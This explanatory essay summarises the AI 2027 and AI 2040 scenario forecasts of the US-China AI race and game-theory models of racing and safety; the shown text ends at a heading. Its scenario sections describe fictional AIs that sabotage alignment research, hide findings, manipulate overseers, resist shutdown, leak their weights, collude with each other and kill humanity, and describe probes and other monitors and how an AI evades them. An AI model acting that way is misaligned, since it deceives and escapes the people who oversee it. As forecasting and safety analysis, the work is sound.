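# The AI race between the United States and China in scenario forecasts: how a narrow lead works and how the race could be slowed

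## What the scenarios are and what they mean by a race

Many forecasters describe the AI race between the United States and China as a contest to build superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Much of the discussion draws on two long scenarios from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells month by month how a US company and its Chinese rival might reach superintelligence within about three years. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes how the US and Chinese governments could agree to delay it.

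### Basic concepts

Developers make an AI model by training a very large neural network. They get better models by improving their algorithms or by using more compute, which is the processing power, mostly in specialized chips, used to train and run AI. *AI 2027* attributes about half of current progress to algorithms. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Weights are much easier to steal than the data center that produced them, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying for the training.

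Misalignment means that an AI has goals its developers did not intend. It can arise because nobody writes a model's behavior line by line. A company can write rules and train a model to follow them, but the AI Futures Project stresses that the company cannot yet look inside the model to confirm that the training worked. Researchers have to infer the model's goals from what it does.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in capability caused by AI systems improving AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, explained on a Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that AI takes over the coding, experiments, analysis and training runs that company researchers do now, and the work speeds up by an amount nobody knows in advance. Forecasters express that speedup as an AI R&D multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much research progress in one week with AI as it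 would in a week and a half without it.

A decisive strategic advantage is enough superiority for one actor to dominate all others. In the scenarios, a company with ample compute and good algorithms automates its own research first. An intelligence explosion then turns its small head start into a large one, which gives the company's country a decisive strategic advantage unless a rival steals the weights or the AI turns out to be misaligned.

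### Forecasts, probabilities and recommendations

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, written to test or convey a forecast. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, beginning with the months up to mid-2025. When it reached an ending, it scrapped the draft and started again. The group drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as companies and governments. The published version has two endings, one more hopeful than the other. The group recommends neither, and its stated goal was predictive accuracy.

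A probability forecast gives odds, for example a 50% chance that some milestone arrives before 2030. It covers every path to that milestone without explaining any of them. A scenario has to pick one path, and the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that this makes uncertainty hard to show. A story cannot easily have the United States nationalize AI "with 38% probability" and then continue, so readers cannot tell which parts are confident predictions and which are guesses.

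Detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but specific ones give people a hypothesis to examine. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening, even though every step was the best guess available.

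The Washington think tank Brookings (2020) warned that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor, which means basing all later estimates on their first one. The AI Futures Project calls anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of its own method. It adds that people rate an event as more probable when they can picture it easily, and a vivid scenario helps them picture it.

The story also becomes less reliable as it goes on. For 2025 and 2026 the group could extend existing trends in compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. For 2027, when AI begins to speed up AI research substantially, it thought the pace could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. The tabletop exercise described on the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page starts in April 2027 of the story because the group regards that as the last point anywhere close to a robust prediction.

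*AI 2040* uses the same form to make a recommendation. It assumes that governments follow the group's advice and forecasts what would happen as a result. The group does not expect governments to reach the agreement at the center of the scenario. It uses a test it calls scenario scrutiny, which means trying to write a plausible story in which a policy works and seeing where the story stops being plausible. When the group tested its own plan for the United States and China to agree to a pause, it noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist, so it added a crash program earlier in the story to develop it.

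Governments often use scenarios more loosely, to explore possible futures. In *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures and expects the real one to contain elements of each. Officials can test a policy against all five. Compared with the GO-Science scenarios, *AI 2027* makes a stronger claim because it offers a best guess, while *AI 2040* makes a weaker claim about what governments will actually do.

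### Authors and readers

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content of *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in a livelier style. Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI. In a scenario published in 2021, he anticipated sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, though the group says he also got many things wrong. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Larsen founded an AI safety advocacy group, and Dean specializes in forecasting the production and use of AI chips.

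Six people signed *AI 2040*: Larsen (who led the project), Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. Alexander did not sign it, but his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presented the plan as a wish list, not another prediction. Four people thus worked on both the forecast of disaster and the proposed remedy. This overlap is a good reason to check the forecast's dates and its picture of China against other sources, though it is not evidence against the forecast.

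The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* drew almost a million visitors to its website in its first weeks. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* praised the sequel's optimism about economic growth but compared its faith in world leaders to a fairy tale.

### When the authors expect superintelligence

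The title *AI 2027* has misled many readers. When the scenario came out, its authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, were later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives them as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

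The median is later than the mode because there are many ways for AI to arrive late and few for it to arrive early. The group illustrates this with a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. If each has a 30% chance of happening, the most likely story includes none of them, yet the chance of at least one is about 66% if the three are independent. Timing also contributed to the gap, because Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when the writing began and moved to 2028 only in February 2025, shortly before publication.

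The medians have since moved in both directions. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's had slipped to December 2030 and Lifland's to the start of 2035. Several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the old modal year with the newer medians. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

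The latest update, from November 10, 2026, forecasts far more abrupt progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027. They mean roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

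A report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, did more than anything else to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that measure. But METR would not have been surprised by any overall speedup from 1.3-fold to 3-fold. And less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive model-based forecast by Lifland and colleagues had given such a speedup by November a chance of under 4%, so their models could be wrong again, in either direction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and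 worried that some people were overreacting.

In *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 under the agreement, so that date is not a forecast of when it will arrive by default. Without the agreement, superintelligence in the story would have arrived in 2030, which matches Larsen's median. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he expected it sooner.

### Companies, states and militaries

People use the word "race" for several competitions with different competitors and prizes. Companies compete to have the best model, which attracts customers and investment. In December 2026, the main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), ByteDance and Zhipu. *AI 2027* avoids singling out real companies by inventing a US leader, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent.

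States compete for power over other states by trying to get superintelligence first, or at least to keep a rival from having it alone. In its summary of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project argues that the leading country would by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage. Other countries would see this coming, so the race would end in a war, a deal or something close to surrender.

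Militaries, meanwhile, compete to field AI weapons, such as drones that find their own targets. They can do this with existing AI, without superintelligence.

The scenarios model the race between companies and the race between states. In them, military AI is mainly a consequence of those races. Governments put AI into their armed forces once it is strong enough, and the feared advantage comes from a superintelligence that plans, hacks and designs weapons better than people can. News about drone programs is therefore weak evidence of whether events are following the scenarios.

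In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is trying to beat both China and its US competitors, and the US competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. A lead is the number of months a follower needs to match the leader's current capability, so its size depends on the follower. Suppose a US company is six months ahead of China and three months ahead of a domestic rival. If it stops work for four months, it loses first place to the domestic rival, but the United States stays ahead of China.

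The writer Max Harms objected early on that *AI 2027* was too quick to assume one leading US company rather than several close competitors. The AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if its lead is only a few months. At the end of 2026, the field looks more like the one Harms described. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the newest frontier model in early December, but Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, found it a step back for many uses and mostly kept using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

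The race between states has also developed less than *AI 2027* assumed. The scenario has the Chinese leadership commit fully to AI in mid-2026 and start merging the country's AI efforts. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that this did not seem to have happened, but noted that its members are not experts on China.

It is also unclear what a state would win by coming first. The AI Futures Project quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year monopoly on AGI while China raced to catch up. It could sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy a year of fast growth and then face a rival with the same technology. The follower will still catch up unless the leader can use its lead to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

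## How AI 2027 makes the race run

In *AI 2027*, a six-month gap between two companies grows within about 18 months into a contest over who will control the world. The scenario reaches that point through a chain of events, each of which depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

### From a chip shortage to a stolen model

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute in mid-2026. Kokotajlo and Lifland put this at 3 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. China had half as many a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million it added, about 800,000 came from Huawei, 450,000 from smuggling and 250,000 from legal imports. Chips made in China are about three years behind the best ones from Taiwan.

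DeepCent does impressive work with this limited supply, but it is about six months behind OpenBrain. That estimate rests partly on a judgment about unreleased models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which was competitive with a model OpenAI had released in December. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the true gap was more than a month, because OpenAI had probably had a comparable model internally for a while.

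China's leader then commits the country to catching up. The government makes AI companies share their ideas immediately, and over the next year it merges the best researchers into a collective led by DeepCent. It sends more than 80% of new AI chips to a single guarded site, the Centralized Development Zone, next to the Tianwan nuclear power plant. At first the collective uses almost half of China's AI compute. The rest runs services such as social media recommendations, or sits in small clusters that are hard to combine. By August 2027 the zone alone holds 60% of the national total. AI 2027 assumes that a state can merge rival companies within a year without losing much research time.

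Pooling does not close the gap, because OpenBrain's own models speed up its research. Agent-1 raises the company's rate of algorithmic progress by half in early 2026, and by January 2027 its successor, Agent-2, triples it. DeepCent gets less help from its weaker models. Chinese intelligence officers believe they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model that may be out of reach by then. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

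The US president responds by authorizing cyberattacks on DeepCent. By this time 40% of China's AI compute is inside the zone, which has no outside network connections, and the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan. AI 2027 assumes that China can break into a US company but that the United States cannot do comparable harm to a Chinese one. If OpenBrain and the zone had been equally well guarded, the American lead would have grown in 2027.

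### Two months behind

In March 2027 OpenBrain finishes Agent-3, which fully automates coding. The company's AI R&D multiplier, which measures how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, rises to 4, then to 10 by June and 25 by August. At 10, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Compute still grows at its usual pace, so the AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold speedup in algorithms makes AI as a whole progress about five times as fast.

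DeepCent is using the stolen Agent-2, which it has trained further, and now has a research progress multiplier of 10. It has 10% of the world's AI compute, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all US companies together. DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain because its last spy there has passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4. Then US investigators catch the spy and the White House tightens chip controls, so the gap is more likely to grow than to shrink.

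Both governments now prepare for the possibility of losing the race. Chinese hawks want to move against Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC produces more than 80% of American AI chips. Doves prefer another attempt at theft. Officials in Washington draft a plan to give OpenBrain the data centers of trailing US companies under the Defense Production Act, a law that grants the president emergency powers over private industry. The transfer would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. The officials also ask the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centers as a last resort. China approaches US diplomats about arms control, but the talks produce no agreement because American officials would rather extend their lead.

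### The branch point

In September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human and about 50 times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and outside a few narrow areas the graders could not tell an honest answer from one that only looked honest, so Agent-4 learned to succeed and to look good. It reasons in long strings of numbers that people cannot read. It plans to design the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than follow OpenBrain's rules.

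While monitoring Agent-4, OpenBrain's older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's network makes it better at some alignment research, which is research into giving AI the goals its developers intend. Noise normally makes a model worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 was sabotaging the work and that the noise disrupted the sabotage. Probes, which are tools that look for telltale patterns in a network's internal activity, also indicate that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and AI takeover when their tasks give them no reason to.

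Neither sign is proof, because probes often raise false alarms and AI systems regularly behave in ways nobody can explain. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it very plausible that a real Agent-4 would not get caught. In that case nobody would have grounds to propose slowing down, and events would follow the worse of the two endings by default.

In the story, the safety team circulates a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. Under public pressure, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of government officials and OpenBrain leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind. They argue that slowing down would give up the American lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project,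 probably by physical attack, or negotiates a treaty at the last minute. As a compromise, OpenBrain's CEO suggests continuing at almost full speed with extra safety training and better monitoring.

If the committee slows down and Agent-4 turns out to be harmless, it has given up the lead for nothing. If it continues and Agent-4 is misaligned, the AI takes control and the lead is worthless to both countries. The members do not know which case they are in, and they have a personal reason to continue. The summary of *AI 2027* points out that the executives and senior defense officials who make the decision stand to lose a lot of power if they slow the research. *AI 2027* splits into two endings at this decision. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so the outcome depends on two members.

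### The race ending

In the first ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and the leadership convinces itself the problem is solved. In November, Agent-4 completes Agent-5 and gives it the sole goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is good enough at office politics to predict what evidence would alarm the committee, and it makes sure none appears.

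By then DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain. The Chinese leader fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have also convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?", and the president agrees. The AI Futures Project describes the following month as probably the last in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control of AI.

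In 2028 DeepCent's newest model, DeepCent-2, works out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals, and the two AIs agree to support each other against humans. Each then warns its own military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. Both governments respond by giving their AIs more control over weapons and factories. By the end of the year Agent-5's factories produce a million robots a month.

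The two governments make peace in 2029 and agree to replace both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to care about the people of both countries. However, the existing AIs design it to serve their own goals. The supposed rivals are now cooperating, so the race is no longer a real contest, but the AIs can still use it to argue for more power. In mid-2030, when robots no longer need human help, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

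### The slowdown ending

In the second ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running but cuts the shared memory through which its copies communicate. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which makes its alignment team about five times as large. The team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about its earlier research. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another, and the team discovers that Agent-4 has been hiding findings that could have exposed it. OpenBrain then shuts it down.

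Safer-1, which replaces Agent-4, has to reason in English that people can read. It is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without someone noticing. Reasoning this way slows AI research a great deal. Agent-4 had multiplied the pace of research by 70, while Safer-1 multiplies it by barely 20. By December 2027 the American lead is gone.

The president now carries out the plan to concentrate compute. The government effectively closes the AI projects of the next five US companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, which ends up with five times as much as DeepCent. China fears this advantage will become insurmountable and considers war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a complete halt, a joint research project and an international inspection agency. Engineers on both sides think the technology for checking compliance could work, but neither government fully trusts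 it or wants to appear to give in, so they reach no agreement.

OpenBrain's researchers read the models' reasoning to see where training goes wrong, and in January 2028 they produce Safer-2, which is aligned. In February its successor, Safer-3, speeds up AI research by a factor of 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent's model. American cyberattacks, and the precautions China has to take against them, slow Chinese progress by 40%. Safer-3 gives the president three options: hold back and be overtaken, race for a decisive victory, or make a deal. The president chooses to race.

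By summer both countries have superintelligence. American diplomats warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. China suspects a trick but agrees to run American-designed tests on its own machines, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has been in charge of security at China's data centers, and the talks end there. The warning is of little use to China, even if it is true, because China can check it only with DeepCent-2's help.

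DeepCent-2 then secretly contacts the American AI, Safer-4, and offers to betray China. The two AIs divide the resources of space according to each side's power, and most go to Safer-4. They also write a peace treaty for the public. They design another Consensus-1 to enforce both agreements, along with chips that can run only that AI. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Around 2030 the AIs help pro-democracy protesters overthrow the Chinese government, and most countries join a world government under American control.

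This ending depends on a lot of good luck. Researchers catch Agent-4 in time, and it lets them shut it down. Alignment turns out to be solvable within a few months. The heads of the rival US companies cooperate instead of suing. China neither attacks nor steals another model during the months when it is level with the United States, and its AI settles for a minority share of space.

The people in charge also have to use their power well. The enlarged Oversight Committee has 10 to 20 members, including the president, and controls the strongest AI in the world. The AI Futures Project thinks a return to democracy and a permanent seizure of power by the committee are both plausible.

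The group acknowledges that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and calls it a best guess at how people might "muddle through", not a plan. The group recommends the agreed delay in *AI 2040* instead. In his comments on the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variant of the story, Kokotajlo also admitted that Agent-4 gives up too easily and would realistically find some way to resist.

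### Which links carry the outcome

The race in AI 2027 depends most on the speed of the intelligence explosion. If AI made research only two or three times as fast, DeepCent would still gain from an American pause, but neither country would risk permanent defeat by being a few months behind. The committee would have time to wait for better evidence. The date in the title could be wrong by several years without changing much else. The AI Futures Project argues similarly in the variant that the course of events depends more on how fast AI takes off than on the year in which it happens.

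Both endings also depend on Agent-4 being misaligned. If it had the goals OpenBrain intended, continuing would simply have given the United States, or the few people in charge of OpenBrain, a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo and Lifland are unsure about this assumption and consider it quite plausible that Agent-4 would care about human welfare at least somewhat.

AI 2027 also assumes that AI stops reasoning in words. It forecasts that this change would come around April 2027, because reasoning in numbers lets a model carry far more information from one step to the next. It acknowledges that the first AIs to automate research might still think in mostly faithful English. Researchers would then find misalignment much more easily, and the story, it says, would be significantly more optimistic. The safer design in the slowdown ending is essentially a return to reasoning in words.

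The theft matters because it shrinks the lead that OpenBrain could have used for safety work. Rebuilding its AI so that people can read its reasoning would take OpenBrain a few months, and its lead is only two months. With the six-month lead it had in 2026, it might have done the same work and stayed ahead. But a larger lead would help only if the committee chose to use it for safety, and in the race ending the same leaders see their lead as a reason to keep going.

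In AI 2027, China's shortage of chips at first makes the race closer, because it pushes Beijing toward theft. Later, in the slowdown ending, the shortage allows OpenBrain to lose ground and then recover. By then AI does the research in both countries, so the side with more compute makes faster progress. Without its fivefold advantage in compute, OpenBrain could have permanently lost the lead to DeepCent when the committee decided to slow down.

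China's merger of its AI companies matters less, although it helps DeepCent stay close and protects it from sabotage. The failed cyberattacks of February 2027 do little except raise tensions.

American diplomacy has a larger effect. China seeks an agreement in August 2027 and again in both endings, but gets none until the AIs are negotiating for everyone. The American refusal in the race ending is especially harmful, because a pause in November could have stopped Agent-5 before it spread through the government. China's leader is willing to make large concessions at that point, so the race continues mainly because the United States is ahead and expects to win.

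### When several AIs stay close together

The variant from 2026 changes two main things. OpenBrain has two strong US competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind it, while DeepCent is more than six months behind. Agent-4 also fights back when humans try to shut it down.

The close competition pushes companies to sell powerful models early, because they need money for more compute. One of NeuroMorph's models updates the software that dispenses medicine in a hospital network. The model removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. NeuroMorph's researchers find that the model had identified the risk but not reported it. After the outcry, Congress requires companies to submit their best models for government testing, and NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute it uses for safety from 4% to 9%, while OpenBrain stays at 3%.

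When evidence against Agent-4 leaks in October 2027, the government has an option it lacked in the original story, because Elaris has a strong, aligned model of its own, Elara-3. Officials have the two AIs test each other. Agent-4 has already deleted the most damaging records, and it casts enough doubt on Elara-3 to leave human experts uncertain. The president still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. The United States temporarily falls behind China, then moves most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which has by now absorbed NeuroMorph.

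Agent-4 has prepared for this by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights and by forming an alliance with DeepCent's AI, Deep-2. Now it releases its weights to the public and offers to help dozens of governments that fear American domination. Washington offers other countries a share of 15% of its AI compute if they let US inspectors check that their data centers are not running Agent-4. Many accept, but more than a dozen refuse, including Russia, India and Brazil.

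In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data center in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Agent-4 and Deep-2 privately estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They expect Elara-3 to overtake them soon because it has more compute, so they offer it a deal. Deep-2 will get 50% of the resources of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will hold the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

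The public part of the deal is an arms control treaty. Governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute for the first few months because nobody has enough treaty-compliant chips yet, and inspectors watch the rest. By the end of 2028, another Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips and enforces a speed limit on development. People keep the Earth but lose three-quarters of the space they could have settled.

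According to the variant, close competition has mixed effects. It makes each company less willing to slow down, but it also brings powerful AI into public view sooner, so voters and governments react earlier. More frontier models make it more likely both that at least one is aligned and that at least one is not. An aligned AI can win human support and does not have to maintain a false story, while a misaligned one can break laws and cause harm whenever that helps, and can look for allies among other misaligned AIs.

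The variant is weak evidence about narrow leads, however. Its author gave little weight to the extra pressure on safety because OpenBrain was already using only 3% of its compute for alignment. The author also made alignment slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*, and acknowledges being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Any of these could explain why people fare better than in the race ending. Kokotajlo found the result a bit too fast and optimistic, but said similar upheavals happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

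The author borrowed Consensus-1 from the original story after trying other endings that did not work, so the similar endings are not independent evidence. The author was unsure whether the similarity reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

### War, a deal or effective surrender

*AI 2027* bases its claim that the race will end in war, a deal or effective surrender on how rivals react to the leader's growing advantage. In its summary, the rivals press for an international agreement while they still have some bargaining power. If they cannot get one, they may go to war rather than accept whatever the leader later imposes.

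The endings do not fit neatly into these categories. In the race ending, the two countries sign a deal, but both have in effect surrendered to their own AIs. In the slowdown ending, China signs what it believes is a fair compromise, and its government falls two years later. The variant includes a limited attack, a treaty and a secret division of space. In each case, AIs make a deal that protects their own interests, and at least one government does not understand what it has signed.

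Stated broadly, the claim is also hard to refute, since a country facing domination can do little except fight, bargain or give in. But it makes two substantive assumptions, that some country will get close to a decisive advantage and that its rivals will notice in time to act. Rivals that notice too late can no longer fight or bargain and can only surrender. The race need not end in any of these three ways if the advantage never becomes decisive.

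## Why a narrow lead puts pressure on safety

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's overseers have to make safety decisions while a rival is two months behind. Game theorists study the same pressure in much simpler models with only a few quantities, such as the size of the lead and how bad it would be to lose. These models show which assumptions make a narrow lead dangerous, but they can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is.

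### The basic racing model

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level.

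The fastest team wins, and the risk of disaster depends only on that team's safety level, which is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't work as intended, it causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it minds the rival winning safely. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

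Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's safety level s, the enmity e and the lead d, measured here in units of capability, not months. The laggard has two options:

- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI is safe with probability s, and a safe AI in the leader's hands is worth 1 − e to the laggard, so this option is worth s(1 − e).
- It can overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions. To make up for its lower capability, it has to set its own safety level just below s − d. That is also its chance of a safe victory, so this option is worth almost s − d.

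The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, so it sets its safety level, s, to the lead divided by the enmity, d/e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.5. The laggard's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it waits (0.5 × 0.6) or overtakes (0.5 − 0.2). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the laggard would expect 0.36 from waiting and 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

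In this model the laggard never wins, because the leader cuts its precautions in advance so that overtaking it is not worth the risk. Halving the enmity between them helps the leader exactly as much as doubling its lead.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues study larger races by giving each team a random capability between zero and some maximum. Skill matters more, compared with cutting corners, when the maximum is higher. They compare three cases that differ in what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2.

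| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The gap between the two best teams tends to be smaller, and each team has less to lose from recklessness because it probably would not have won anyway. An exception occurs when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

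More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities raises the risk. A team that does not know the ranking improves its odds of winning only slightly by giving up a little safety. In a race that everyone knows to be close, the same small cut can turn certain defeat into certain victory, so the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead. A leader that knows its lead is large can keep more of its precautions, but this does not make up for the danger of the close races. Teams are always safest when they know no team's capability, including their own. However, if enmity is low and skill matters little, they can be safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own.

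This result depends on teams choosing their precautions only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. They find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its internal models until release can build up a lead before its rival notices. The longer it can hide them, the more tempting it is to cheat. Information about who is ahead can make a one-time race worse, but here it helps firms hold each other to a slower pace. AI companies revise their plans constantly, so this second model probably fits them better, at least until progress becomes too fast for them to respond.

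### When the laggard takes the risks

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a smaller lead is sometimes safer, whereas in the basic two-team model it never is. In their model, states learn over time how to use a dangerous technology more safely, so each must decide whether to deploy it now or wait.

If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is not far behind, it deploys a technology it does not yet understand because that is its best chance of winning. Catching up makes such a laggard more careful, which lowers the shared risk.

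China would be a more dangerous rival if it were capable, several months behind and deeply afraid of American dominance. That is not a reason for the United States to let it catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) finds that rules that slow only one country's AI can raise the risk for the whole world. Such rules can take effect when AI is already very capable, and let the follower catch up at the most dangerous time.

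### Does safety cost speed?

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. If it reduced speed by only half a unit, the laggard would have to give up twice as much safety to overtake. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 could then maintain a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. The pressure on safety is therefore stronger for precautions that slow development more.

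Real precautions probably vary a lot in how much they slow a company down. A company that spends 3% of its compute on alignment, as OpenBrain does in the later variant of *AI 2027*, gains little speed by cutting that to zero. Replacing its best model with one whose reasoning people can read, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, slows it far more. A narrow lead is most likely to rule out precautions that slow a company this much.

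Haste can also slow a developer down. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that rushed development could cause minor accidents, and the leader could lose momentum in the public backlash. Companies that expected this would have a selfish reason to be careful.

But making a technology safer does not always reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues describe risk compensation, in which people respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly. Suppose two states refuse to deploy their most powerful AI because it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and instead use a weaker one with a 5% chance. If researchers reduce the powerful AI's risk to 15%, both states may decide that it is now worth using. The risk from each deployment would then rise from 5% to 15%.

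If speed itself is dangerous, taking more precautions without slowing down removes only part of the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs during the period between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets how much of their compute goes to capability research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%, mainly because safety researchers have more time to learn. If every lab keeps racing but raises the share of compute it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance falls only to 53.6%.

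Gan separates two reasons for racing. Each lab wants the commercial prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe in a race is 75%, and about 44% if that chance is 25%.

These figures depend heavily on the model's inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research and calculates how strongly the contest must motivate them to do so. The model therefore shows what could explain a very fast race, but it is not evidence that labs are racing that hard.

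### Is there one prize?

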